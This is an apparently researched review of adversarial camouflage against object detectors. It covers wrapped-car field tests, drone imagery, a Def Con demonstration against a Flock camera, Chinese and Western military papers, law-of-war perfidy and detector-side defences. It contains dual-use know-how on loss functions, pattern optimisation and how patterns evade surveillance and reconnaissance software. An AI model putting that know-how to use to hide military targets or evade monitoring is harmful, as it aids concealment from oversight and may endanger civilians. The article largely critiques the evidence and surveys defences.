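The same detectors, trained on the same pictures, often failed in simulation, so training on COCO could explain the difference only if it helps more with photographs than with computer graphics. That is plausible, since COCO consists of photographs, and it would also explain why the detectors missed so many plain cars in the simulator.

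Light is harder to judge because about a week passed between the two sets of photographs while the film was printed and fitted. The researchers cite this gap as one reason why SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the bare one, but it also affects the YOLOv5 result. By a stricter version of average precision, which also rewards tightly fitting boxes, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR scored slightly higher on the wrapped car than on the bare one. So the photographs of the wrapped car may have been easier for the detectors. If so, the wrap's true effect on YOLOv5 could be larger than 13 points.

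The drop could also have little to do with the optimisation. A sound test needs a control with an ordinary patterned wrap, and the study has none. In PADetBench, random noise alone lowered average recall by 12 points, close to the 13 points that YOLOv5 lost here. A second wrap would have added to the cost, which the researchers already describe as extremely high.

### Evening light

The researchers took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5's miss rate fell from 17% by day to 7.6%, Faster R-CNN's from 10.4% to 0.5%, and SSD's from 12.7% to zero.

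Di and colleagues conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage, because the camera no longer captures the fine texture and the detector relies on the car's outline, wheels and windows. Some simulations also show this weakening. In the DCI street scene, for example, NUDT's pattern worked far better at noon than at night.

But there are no evening photographs of the bare car, and the evening set seems to have been easier. SSD missed the bare car in 14% of the daytime photographs and the wrapped car in none of the evening ones. A weaker pattern can't explain that, because even a pattern with no effect should only leave the wrapped car as easy to find as the bare one. The distances, the angles or the absence of glare must have helped SSD, and may have helped YOLOv5 too.

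### "Cell phone" from above

The most striking results come from 26 photographs taken by a small drone. YOLOv5 labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and YOLOv9 and DETR both a cell phone. (YOLOv9 and DETR are not in the paper's list of detectors.) Di and colleagues reason that an overhead camera captures mostly the patterned roof and hardly any of the wheels or grille. They infer a fundamental weakness because detectors of several designs all made such errors, and they warn that it matters for aerial surveillance.

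The paper gives only examples of the labels assigned to the wrapped car, with no miss rate for it and no drone photographs of the bare car. Those labels may have little to do with the wrap. Liu and colleagues, who left steep camera angles out of their own images, found that a COCO-trained detector always labelled a simulated car seen from the top as a cell phone, with a confidence of at least 0.9. From above, a car is a rounded rectangle with dark glass, and COCO has many pictures of phones but few of car roofs.

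An American study supports the same reading. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues took a Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO and tested it on overhead pictures of cars without patches. Its average precision was 0.00. The same kind of detector scored 0.45 after further training on such pictures.

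All four detectors were trained on COCO, which is a simpler explanation for why they mislabel a car seen from above than a shared weakness to the pattern. A few photographs of the Peugeot without the pattern, taken from the same height, would have shown which explanation is right. Either way, a drone operator looking for vehicles would use a detector trained on overhead images, and the Xi'an test did not include one.

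### A Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues, of the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University, also ran their own full-size test. They fixed printed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and laid others on the ground along its route. A drone filmed the Jeep as it drove around a property in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres up. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 22 video sequences and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

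The same method had worked well on edited images, where a large optimised patch lowered the average precision of the detector trained on overhead pictures of cars from 0.45 to zero. A random patch of the same size lowered it to 0.27.

The most likely reason for the failure is that the prints were too small. One of the patches was 160 pixels across in satellite images with 30 cm pixels, so it spanned 48 metres on the ground. The print was 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. The researchers found that even in an edited image, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. They varied the size during optimisation for only one patch, and it did not help. When they photographed the prints up close with a phone, the detector drew false boxes on them, so printing had not ruined the patterns.

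The patches were also meant as decoys, not camouflage. They trigger many false detections within their own area, which draws attention away from real objects nearby. The researchers point out that putting a decoy on the vehicle you want to hide makes little sense, but they did it so they could film the patch against many backgrounds.

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because Du and colleagues in Australia had already had some success with real cars, using patches designed for the filming location and the size of a car roof. Together, the two tests suggest that a patch can work from drone height if its designer knows roughly how large it will appear. Someone hiding from an unknown drone would have to guess that size.

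### The patterned Toyota

In August 2026, a wrapped car got much more publicity than the Peugeot had. Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a roadside camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The camera was made by Flock, which sells number-plate readers to police departments.

Swearingen's software generates a pattern, tests it against detectors, and adjusts it if they still find the object. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he had run about 31 million tests and could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. These reportedly include software used in systems associated with Flock, so the pattern may have been developed partly against software like the camera's.

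The first reports described a successful test. Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) said that the camera recorded the Yaris but the camera's detection software logged nothing, although Swearingen admitted that the wheels had been a challenge. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) was more careful, noting that this was a single test and that Donut Media, the motoring channel working with Swearingen, had not yet released its video.

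The result looked weaker in the video. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported in September that the camera identified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the whole body wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team had to cover the windows too, blocking the driver's view, before the camera failed to trigger.

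Even that success came against an easier threshold. Swearingen said the Flock camera saves a picture only when its confidence that the picture shows a car is at least 75%, whereas the Xi'an researchers counted any detection above 25%. They recorded a drop from 0.90 to 0.74 in one photograph as a failed attack, but it would have been just enough to get past the Flock camera. Scores from different software aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in thresholds is large enough to matter more than the difference between the two patterns.

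The reports don't give the number of passes, distances or angles for the Yaris, and they don't mention a comparison with plain film over the windows, which might have worked just as well. The demonstration is a much weaker measurement than the Peugeot study, but it shows what happened on one car before and after its windows were covered. The result is consistent with Di and colleagues' suspicion that uncovered glass and wheels helped the detector find their own car.

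That is a practical problem for hiding a moving car, because the driver has to see out and the wheels have to turn. A parked vehicle's windows can be covered, but they have to be uncovered before it leaves.

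## Why do defence authors treat it as concealment technology?

Armies hide equipment because an opponent who can't find it can't aim at it. For most of the past century, people searched for it with binoculars or in photographs, so armies designed nets and paint to fool people. Drones and satellites now collect more pictures than people can look at, and software increasingly goes through them first. Defence authors reason that a pattern that defeats the software protects equipment the way a net protected it from human observers.

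### When software looks first

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, explains that detectors on drones, vehicles and fixed sensors are often the first stage of a chain that alerts human operators or other software to people and equipment. A weakness at that stage can therefore do disproportionate damage. The paper treats adversarial camouflage both as a possible capability for friendly forces and as a threat.

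Suppose a drone takes 10,000 pictures in a day and a detector passes 200 of them to an analyst, who never sees the rest. If a truck appears only in the other 9,800, the analyst won't see it, even if its paint would look absurd to a person.

An adversarial pattern conceals a vehicle only if the opponent lets the detector discard pictures and the pattern works against that particular detector. It also has to work in every picture the opponent takes of the vehicle, but papers usually report the share of images in which a detector fails. If a pattern hides a truck in 70% of views, and a drone photographs it from ten unrelated positions, the truck escapes detection in all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 94% per view, it does so about half the time. The real odds are better because pictures of one vehicle resemble each other, but a pattern with a good score per image can still conceal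 a vehicle poorly.

Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, raises a different objection: he questions whether adversarial patches count as camouflage. Van Etten works at IQT Labs, part of an American organisation that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. He made 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, and found the patches on average 24% more detectable than the vehicles they were supposed to hide.

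### The same argument in Europe

European defence researchers used the language of concealment before the Chinese missile engineers discussed below did. Lars Aurdal and colleagues in Norway published *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels* in 2019. The Dutch paper from TNO (2020) proposed patches as an alternative to camouflage nets. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (2022) cites both papers and states its military purpose in its title.

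The Fraunhofer researchers tried to make a pattern that resembles existing army camouflage. They used five fixed colour palettes, including forest, desert and night colours, and let the program change only how the colours were arranged. The program scatters 256 points over a square, gives each point a colour from the palette, and colours every pixel mainly according to the nearest point. This produces straight-edged patches like those of traditional splinter camouflage.

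The edges between patches have to be slightly soft, so that the program can calculate how moving a point affects the detector. If dᵢ is the distance from a pixel to point i, that point's share of the pixel's colour is

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dₖ/τ),

where τ is 0.001. Take a pixel at a distance of 0.010 from a green point and 0.012 from a brown one, with all other points far away. It comes out 88% green and 12% brown. If the brown point were 0.020 away, the pixel would be almost pure green.

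The researchers tested the patterns on computer-generated people, replacing their clothes in each image. YOLOv10's average precision was 0.70 with a random arrangement of the night palette and 0.26 with an optimised one. For the other palettes, optimisation lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. Both arrangements use the same colours and kind of shapes, so the drop comes from the optimisation.

Changing the palette after optimisation removed most of the effect, so an army couldn't optimise a pattern in woodland colours and reprint it in desert ones. The researchers ran no physical tests and say they do not claim physical stealth.

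### The same methods as safety research

Civilian papers such as *RAUCA* present very similar methods as a way to find faults in software. *GANmouflage* (2022), which hides objects from people instead of software, lists hiding solar panels and utility boxes as useful applications and hiding military equipment among the harmful ones. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* warns of risks to autonomous systems, but also mentions that defence intelligence uses vehicle detectors.

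Military researchers often use the civilian justification too. Sun and colleagues, at the Academy of Military Sciences, begin with threats to self-driving cars and facial recognition, but soon object that an earlier method is unsuitable for moving objects "like soldiers and cars".

The change of purpose is more obvious in *HE-DMDeception* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the PLA's Army Engineering University, NUDT and the PLA's Naval Research Institute. It opens with autonomous driving, robotics and virtual reality, but at the end of the results it describes the objective as "counteracting intelligent reconnaissance". The researchers trained a pattern generator on 518 photographs of snow, forest, desert, sand and grassland and 200 images of camouflage, then tested the finished pattern on FCA's simulated street scenes.

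They report that the pattern lowered the share of cars detected to 50% for YOLOv8, 55% for RT-DETR and 20% for Faster R-CNN. All five of their detector scores are multiples of 5, which is unlikely with 3,000 test images unless they rounded them. The comparison with FCA is also unreliable. The FCA scores for four detectors match those from Wang and colleagues' toy-car test, but for three of these detectors the plain-car scores come from simulation. The FCA score listed for YOLOv8 matches the one Wang and colleagues gave for YOLOv5. The paper reports no test with human viewers, although fooling them is half of its stated aim.

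Safety testing and concealment require different evidence. A safety researcher can show that a driving system is dangerous by finding a few realistic views in which it misses a car. Someone hiding a missile launcher needs detectors to miss it from nearly all views, including ones the camouflage designer didn't anticipate.

### The CALT paper: "deception" and "camouflage"

Yang and colleagues, the engineers at the missile maker CALT, say from the start that they want to protect high-value targets. They describe automated reconnaissance as mature and widely used, and call research on countering it urgent.

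They measure two kinds of success. "Deception" means that the software gives the target any wrong label. "Camouflage" means that it gives the target the label the designer chose, in this case a civilian car. The loss function reflects both aims:

L = L_target + 0.25 · L_ori.

L_target moves the label towards "civilian car", and L_ori moves it away from the correct class. When the engineers removed L_target, the software still got 92.3% of the labels wrong, but none of them were "civilian car". It is therefore much easier to make the software give a wrong label than to make it give a particular wrong label.

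The targets come from the "Huiyan Action" contest images, which mostly show military equipment but also include airliners. The engineers built classifiers from two older networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and tested patches on both together. Without patches, the combined classifier identified 95.7% of targets correctly. The table shows results for patches optimised on the VGG classifier. The pixel change is the most the patch could add to or subtract from a colour value, presumably on a scale of 0 to 255.

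| Share of image covered | Largest pixel change | Correct label (%) | Labelled civilian car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 48.1 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 60 | 42.7 | 0.2 |
| 30% | 60 | 27.7 | 6.2 |
| 60% | 10 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 30 | 26.6 | 9.5 |
| 60% | 60 | 6.0 | 42.5 |

The strongest patch lowered accuracy to 6.0%. It caused 38.2% of targets to be misidentified as civilian cars according to the paper's text, but 42.5% going by its table. The higher figure is probably right, because it matches the reported lead of 30.9 percentage points over a rival method that achieved 11.6%.

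Small or faint patches almost never produced the "car" label. Splitting the largest patch into four circles with the same total area lowered the relabelling rate from 42.5% to 24.3%. That would be a problem on a real vehicle, where hatches, wheels and weapons break up the surface.

The 94% rate of wrong labels also overstates how well the targets are hidden, because it counts a tank labelled as a howitzer as a success, even though a howitzer is still a military target. A warship labelled as a car would count too, but a car at sea would look suspicious. The paper doesn't break the errors down by class, so it is unclear how many of the wrong labels would have protected the target.

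The experiment is also a long way from a painted vehicle. The engineers added the patches to existing images digitally:

X_adv = M ⊙ patch + X_ori.

X_ori is the original image and M is a mask that selects a circle. The formula adds the pattern to the original image, so the tank's own colours and shadows still show through, whereas a printed sheet would cover them. A circle covering 60% of a square image is 87% as wide as the image, so it would usually extend onto the ground or sky around the target.

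Unlike a classifier, reconnaissance software also has to find the target in a much larger scene. Yang and colleagues tried this harder task in a short test on ships seen from above, using patches smaller than 2% of each ship's bounding box and counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. YOLOv5's recall fell from 33.7% to 16.2%, so the patches hid about half of the ships it had been finding. But even without patches it missed two-thirds of the ships, and the paper includes no comparison with random patches of the same size.

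### A jeep that passes for a tractor

Duan and colleagues, at the army colleges, tested relabelling on a physical object. Their method, Adv-Camou, covers a jeep's body with a single pattern that makes classifiers label the jeep as a tractor or a traffic light. They optimised the pattern on four classifiers at once, then put a 3D-printed model of the tractor version on a turntable and filmed it with a phone.

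Across five videos, the Inception-v3 classifier labelled the jeep a tractor in 1,410 of 2,126 frames, or 66%. The rate ranged from 58% to 72% between videos. Inception-v3 was one of the four classifiers used to design the pattern, so the test doesn't show how well the printed model would work against software that wasn't used in the design. The researchers don't report filming a plain model or one with a random pattern.

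They tested unfamiliar classifiers in simulation. The table gives the percentage of images to which each classifier assigned the intended label, in bright and dim light.

| Classifier | Tractor, bright | Tractor, dim | Traffic light, bright | Traffic light, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (used in design) | 89.2 | 75.0 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| DenseNet-169 | 71.7 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Xception-71 | 49.2 | 30.8 | 21.7 | 58.3 |
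| NASNet | 86.7 | 76.7 | 30.0 | 39.2 |

Covering the jeep with ordinary pictures of tractors worked at most 5.8% of the time, so the optimisation made a large difference. The tractor label was usually easier to produce than the traffic light label, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the wheels that jeeps and tractors share. A shipping container, which has no wheels, was easier to pass off as a traffic light than the jeep was.

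This suggests that a military lorry would be easiest to disguise as a similar vehicle, such as a civilian lorry or farm vehicle. Those labels would also be the most useful, because an analyst would expect to see such vehicles on a road. Duan and colleagues don't propose this, though. They chose a car because cars matter to driving safety, and they say the work could make recognition systems more secure and help protect privacy. But their method does what the CALT engineers call camouflage.

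### When is a civilian disguise lawful?

Camouflage that makes a detector classify a howitzer as a civilian car raises a legal question that simply hiding the howitzer does not. The main rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty to which China is a party. It allows ruses of war, which are acts that mislead an opponent without breaking any other rule of the law of war, and lists camouflage and decoys as examples.

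The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the opponent to believe that the law requires them to protect someone or something, while intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples.

Suppose a crew parks a howitzer in a wood, and its camouflage pattern makes a drone's software label it a car. If the crew only wants to avoid an attack, this looks like a ruse, because the crew isn't using the false label to kill or capture anyone. But suppose an armoured vehicle approaches a guard post whose automated guns don't fire on civilian cars. Its pattern makes the guns' software label it a car, and its crew opens fire once it is close enough. The crew has then used a false civilian identity to kill, which the rule forbids.

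A harder case is a howitzer that keeps firing from a wood while the drones' software classifies it as a car. The false label doesn't help the howitzer get closer to the enemy, but it may protect it while its crew attacks.

It is also unclear whether a machine can be a victim of perfidy, since the rule refers to an opponent's confidence. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, published in June 2026 by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, proposes that a system commits "AI-to-AI perfidy" if it deliberately imitates protected status to make an opposing system hold back as the law requires, and intends to exploit that restraint for an attack. Unlike the howitzer that stays silent, the guard-post attack fits this definition closely, except that a painted pattern rather than a system does the imitating.

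CALT's distinction between deception and camouflage therefore has some legal importance. When a detector labels a howitzer "civilian car", as the designer intended, an opponent has reason to think the law protects it, which is not the case when the detector misses the howitzer or labels it a vase. Armies that expect such disguises may also stop trusting the "civilian car" label, which would put people in real civilian cars at greater risk.

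It is also unclear who is responsible when a pattern causes a weapon to hit the wrong target. The legal duties of an attacker might fall on either the side using the weapon or the side that fooled it. Kwik's *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) proposes dividing these duties based on foreseeable harm. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* notes that few people have studied how such patterns fit the rules on perfidy and on precautions to protect civilians.

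### Chen's wargame

Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, looks at what concealment might achieve in a battle. Chen divides the kill chain into six steps, following American doctrine, and adds up the time each one takes:

T = T_find + T_fix + T_track + T_target + T_engage + T_assess.

Finding a target means spotting something that might be worth attacking, and fixing it means establishing what and where it is. Chen expects AI to shorten most steps in the chain, and adversarial patterns to lengthen finding, fixing, targeting and damage assessment. In this account, a pattern does not directly affect tracking, but the sensors following the target keep sending misleading images to the software used in later steps. If the opponent never identifies the target, the time to fix it becomes infinite and the chain breaks.

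A sum is a simplification, because armies can carry out several steps at once and locate a target with radar or intercepted radio signals as well as cameras. But it shows why a delay at the start could matter even if the software eventually recovers.

Chen tested the idea in *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial wargame. A blue force with a reconnaissance drone and F-35 fighters attacked a red airfield defended by F-22s and air-defence missiles. Chen ran the attack first with normal detection, then on the assumption that the red side had disguised the target with adversarial textures or spotlights.

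| Measure | Normal detection | Weakened detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection time | 1 second | 358 seconds |
| Location time | 1 second | 705 seconds |
| Ammunition used | 6 | 16 |
| Aircraft lost | 0 | 4 |
| Length of mission | About 6 minutes | About 31 minutes |

In the second run, the drone could not identify the target until it was about 3 nautical miles away. Red's air defences shot the drone down, and the blue commander called off the attack. The 31 minutes are therefore the length of a failed mission.

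But the game contained no pattern and no detector. Chen represented the camouflage by changing a detection coefficient from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The game shows what could follow if reconnaissance became much worse, but it isn't evidence that paint would have that effect. If the coefficient stands for the share of detections that survive, the wrap on the real Peugeot gives a value of about 0.86 for YOLOv5 and 0.98 for RT-DETR. The first is near the weak end of Chen's range, and the second is beyond it.

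Chen reports one result for each condition, so it is unclear how much depended on the random value or on the commander's choices. The target was also an airfield, which does not move, so in a real war the attacker would probably already know its coordinates and could strike it without using recognition software. A mobile launcher would have been a better test, because an opponent has to find it again each time it moves.

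Chen also predicts that adversarial examples will slow the adoption of AI by armed forces. If so, even an unreliable pattern could help the side hiding its equipment, because an opponent who distrusts its software has to assign more people to look at pictures. But those people would be more likely to notice brightly patterned vehicles.

### Tanks and painted trucks

Despite the military interest, Chinese researchers seem to have published very little on adversarial paint for tanks. The CALT engineers include main battle tanks in their test but give no separate result for them. PhyCamo's designers collected pictures of a model tank, but their main paper covers only cars. Chen cites a 2021 study by Haifeng Li and colleagues in which software misidentified tanks and other military units in radar images. Li's team altered the images after the radar had produced them, so the study is little evidence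 of what paint could do.

Part of the reason is probably that simulators and 3D models for cars are readily available. A tank would also be harder to cover with one continuous pattern, because its turret turns and its tracks throw mud over the hull.

Chinese military researchers also publish on the opposite task, detecting tanks. Wu, Lian and colleagues created simulated drone pictures of tanks for *ST1.0*, a February 2026 paper from the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy, because real combat images are scarce. They trained three detectors on these pictures and tested them on a public collection and on images from the war in Ukraine. Average precision fell as the test images became more like real combat, with best scores of 54.5% on the public collection and 42.3% on the Ukraine images. Detectors like these already struggle with tanks that have no adversarial paint, though the simulated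 pictures could also help someone design an adversarial pattern for a tank.

The clearest sign of an army using paint against software comes from Russia. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, June 2026) describes photographs of Russian army trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over dark green paint. The paint appears to be a response to Ukrainian drones, which increasingly use software to recognise vehicles far behind the front. According to *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (Radionavigation Laboratory, University of Texas, 2026), the stripes make the trucks look unlike the images used to train the software.

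Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone optimised the stripes against a detector, so the stripes are closer to the random patterns that researchers use as controls. Their effect is unknown. Newdick presumes that the paint is meant to work while a drone is searching on its own, before any person looks at its video. The striped trucks are much easier for people to see than plain green ones, even through a drone's camera. The paint may not affect infrared cameras at all. The painters covered the wheels and tyres, which designers of full-coverage camouflage usually leave bare.

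## What can the side running the detector do about it?

The operator of a detector can change its software overnight, while a camouflage pattern stays the same until someone repaints the vehicle. The operator can also check more frames, add other kinds of sensor or have people review more of the images. All of these responses take extra resources, and a camouflage designer can adapt to most of them.

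### Changing or combining detectors

The easiest response is to switch to a detector that the designer didn't attack. Patterns transfer poorly between detectors, and the wrap on the real Peugeot had little effect on newer ones. An operator can also run two detectors and keep every box that either of them draws. YOLOv5 missed the wrapped Peugeot in 17% of photographs and RT-DETR missed it in 2.5%, so both would have missed it in at most 2.5%. Detectors tend to fail on the same difficult views, so the actual figure is probably higher than the 0.4% expected if their errors were unrelated.

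Running two detectors takes more computing power, which is scarce on a small drone, and the operator has to deal with false detections from both. The camouflage designer can counter the second detector by optimising the pattern against several detectors at once, as the Harbin group does.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested a way to recover from the theft of a model. The operator splits the training pictures into several parts, trains a model on each, and uses one model while keeping the others in reserve. But each model then learns from fewer pictures. Under an attack made without inside knowledge, a model trained on all the pictures was right 18% of the time, compared with 10–12% for models trained on a third of them. The method therefore makes sense only if theft is likely.

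### Retraining on altered pictures

An operator can add pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training set so that the detector learns to recognise them. The camouflage designer can then optimise a new pattern against the retrained detector, so researchers also need to test a defence using patterns made by someone who knows how it works.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, August 2026) does this for detectors that find cars in images taken from above. The researchers work in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Their method needs only a few hundred labelled pictures from the place where the camera will operate.

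Training has three stages. The first is ordinary retraining on the site's pictures. The second blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the detector has to learn from the cars themselves, and pastes a square of random noise onto each car, so the detector gets used to odd patches on roofs. A detector trained this way tends to report anything that isn't black, so the third stage mixes ordinary backgrounds back in.

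The table gives YOLOv3's average confidence for the cars in 63 test pictures of a side street. Higher is better for the operator.

| Training | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made with knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Compared with ordinary retraining, ARMOR lowers the detector's confidence by 0.04 on clean pictures and raises it by 0.48 against a patch made with knowledge of the defence. Average confidence against that patch is 0.62, but the standard deviation is 0.20, so about a quarter of the cars would fall below the usual threshold of 0.5 if the scores follow a bell curve. The researchers also tried five variations on the attack, and the strongest lowered the average to 0.48.

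Most of the gain came from blacking out the backgrounds. Against defence-aware patches, the random squares raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59. The black backgrounds also caused so many false detections that average precision on clean pictures fell from 100% to 64%, but the last stage restored it.

The defence also worked against a printed patch on a car roof. Average confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR, 0.38 with ordinary retraining and 0.01 with the original detector. ARMOR did less well with motion blur. Its confidence on fast-moving toy cars without a patch was 0.65, compared with 0.95 after ordinary retraining, probably because the detector had learned to rely on details of the car that blur removes.

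Wang and colleagues tested patches on roofs and strips on the ground, but not paint over a whole vehicle. The closest evidence on full coverage comes from clothing. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), from Tsinghua University and Huawei, used adversarial training, which attacks the detector during training so that it learns to resist. PBCAT adds two attacks to each image: a strong patch on some of the objects, limited to the areas where the detector is most sensitive, and faint noise over the whole image. It reuses calculations, which keeps the amount of computation close to that of normal training.

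The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision for people in per cent. The designers of each attack had full knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | No pattern | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC, which masks patches | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| FNC, which filters the network's internal signals | 96.8 | 53.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
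| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than a point and was the only one of the three defences to retain much accuracy against patterns covering all of a person's clothes. When the researchers trained with patches alone, the detector scored only 1.6% and 0.8% against the two clothing patterns. ARMOR's random squares may therefore do little against full-coverage camouflage, although its black backgrounds could still help.

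PBCAT's protection also varied between detectors. DN-DETR, a transformer detector, scored 57% against AdvCaT but only 17% against AdvTexture. The tests did not include the YOLO family, which most vehicle studies use.

Results for car camouflage are less encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested five defences against PAV-Camou on Faster R-CNN. Adversarial training worked best, but the pattern still succeeded at least 75.6% of the time. They used an older form of adversarial training than PBCAT, so a newer one might do better.

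### Masking suspicious patches

Masking software searches an image for areas that resemble an adversarial patch and blanks them out before the image reaches the detector. An operator can add it quickly because the detector doesn't have to change. But the software has to recognise the patch and leave enough of the car visible.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several masking methods on 41 vehicles in CARLA. The best, PatchZero trained on examples of attacks, kept average precision at 75–76% against three kinds of patch, compared with 81% on clean cars. Against AdvCaT, average precision was only 41%, compared with 39% with no defence, because PatchZero had learned to recognise noisy patches and AdvCaT imitates ordinary camouflage.

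In one example from the ARMOR tests, another masking method found and masked only one of two roof patches, and the detector still missed the car with the masked patch. Full-coverage camouflage makes the problem worse, because masking the whole pattern would remove the vehicle from the image.

### Using several frames

A camouflage pattern that works from one position may fail from another, so an operator can combine several views. Yang and colleagues at Tsinghua built REIN-EAD, a system that chooses where the camera should move next. One network combines each new picture with a memory of earlier ones, and a second picks the movement most likely to reduce uncertainty.

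In CARLA, four attacks lowered an undefended detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%. REIN-EAD scored 83% on clean cars and 82–83% under attack. The defense therefore did not reduce accuracy on clean cars, though the undefended detector saw only one view.

The patches covered a quarter of the car's outline as seen from the front, so a camera moving round the car would soon see unpainted bodywork that full-coverage camouflage would hide. The four attacks also weren't designed to defeat REIN-EAD. In a separate test on scanned household and other objects, attacks designed around the defence succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 3–4% for ordinary attacks made with access to the classifier and 100% for attacks on an undefended classifier.

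Moving the camera isn't enough by itself. In face recognition tests, an attack optimised across viewpoints, as vehicle camouflage usually is, still succeeded 77% of the time when the defence combined random views. REIN-EAD cut the success rate to 7%. A drone can circle a suspicious object, but this uses battery and may expose the drone. Satellites and street cameras can't circle an object.

Ordinary video also provides repeated views. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that, at 30 frames a second, a pattern that fools the detector in 99% of frames would still fail once every 3.3 seconds, which they consider often enough to track a vehicle.

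The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, as the report acknowledges in a note, but neighbouring frames are almost identical. If the view changed meaningfully only every 2 seconds, the average wait would be 200 seconds, long enough for a truck at 50 km/h to travel 2.8 km. But a pattern as weak as the Peugeot's wrap would rarely fool the detector across even a few different views.

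### Adding infrared and radar

Paint that fools an ordinary camera does little to hide a vehicle's heat or radar echo. The camouflage designer needs a separate countermeasure for each sensor, and the countermeasures have to work together. This is difficult but not impossible, since Tsinghua's aluminium stickers hid two real cars from an infrared detector.

For radar, the RAND researchers simulated 30 cm wide metal corner reflectors on military vehicles. The reflectors lowered a radar detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the detector restored it to 56%. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could lead an operator to send a camera to look.

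More sensors add weight, cost and power use, and the operator needs a sensible rule for combining their outputs. Suppose a system uses a camera, a radar and a radio receiver, and reports a vehicle only if at least two of them detect it. If the camera misses a painted truck and the truck's crew keeps the radio off, the system won't report the truck even though the radar detected it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, but in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a continuous record of each object, even when the sensors disagree about what it is.

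### Sending pictures to a person

In RAND's scenario, people check the detections that the software reports. That catches false alarms but not hidden vehicles, because a missed vehicle produces nothing to check. The operator needs other signs that a picture is doubtful, such as a low-confidence box or a heat source where the software found no vehicle in the camera image. The RAND researchers also suggest running the detector on each picture at several sizes and sending conflicting results to a person, since a pattern that works at one size may fail at another.

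Analysts who check a random sample of the pictures a detector discards can find a pattern that fools every automatic test. If the detector discards 9,800 pictures in a day and 20 of them show the same painted truck, an analyst who looks at 1% of them (98 pictures) has an 18% chance of seeing the truck at least once. Checking 5% (490 pictures) raises the chance to 64%. The most effective patterns tend to be conspicuous, so a person who sees one will probably notice it. A designer can make the pattern look more natural, but this usually makes it less effective against the detector.

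### Do RAND's assumptions still hold?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. They argued that an attacker needs too much information, that patches would have to be impractically large, and that several sensors together would catch what one missed.

To measure how much knowing about a classifier helps an attacker, the researchers attacked a small one that identified objects in tiny photographs. Its accuracy was 73% before the attack. The table shows its accuracy under attack, depending on what the attacker knew about it.

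| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8 |
| Training pictures and network design | 10 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| Training pictures only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

Attackers with complete knowledge of the detector did only 10 points better than attackers with none, which is weak support for the argument that attackers need a lot of information. But the attackers could alter every pixel digitally, and the researchers suspect that the pictures were so uniform that the attackers' substitute model closely resembled the real detector. Painted patterns depend much more on the detector they were made for, so the argument may be right even though this experiment supports it only weakly.

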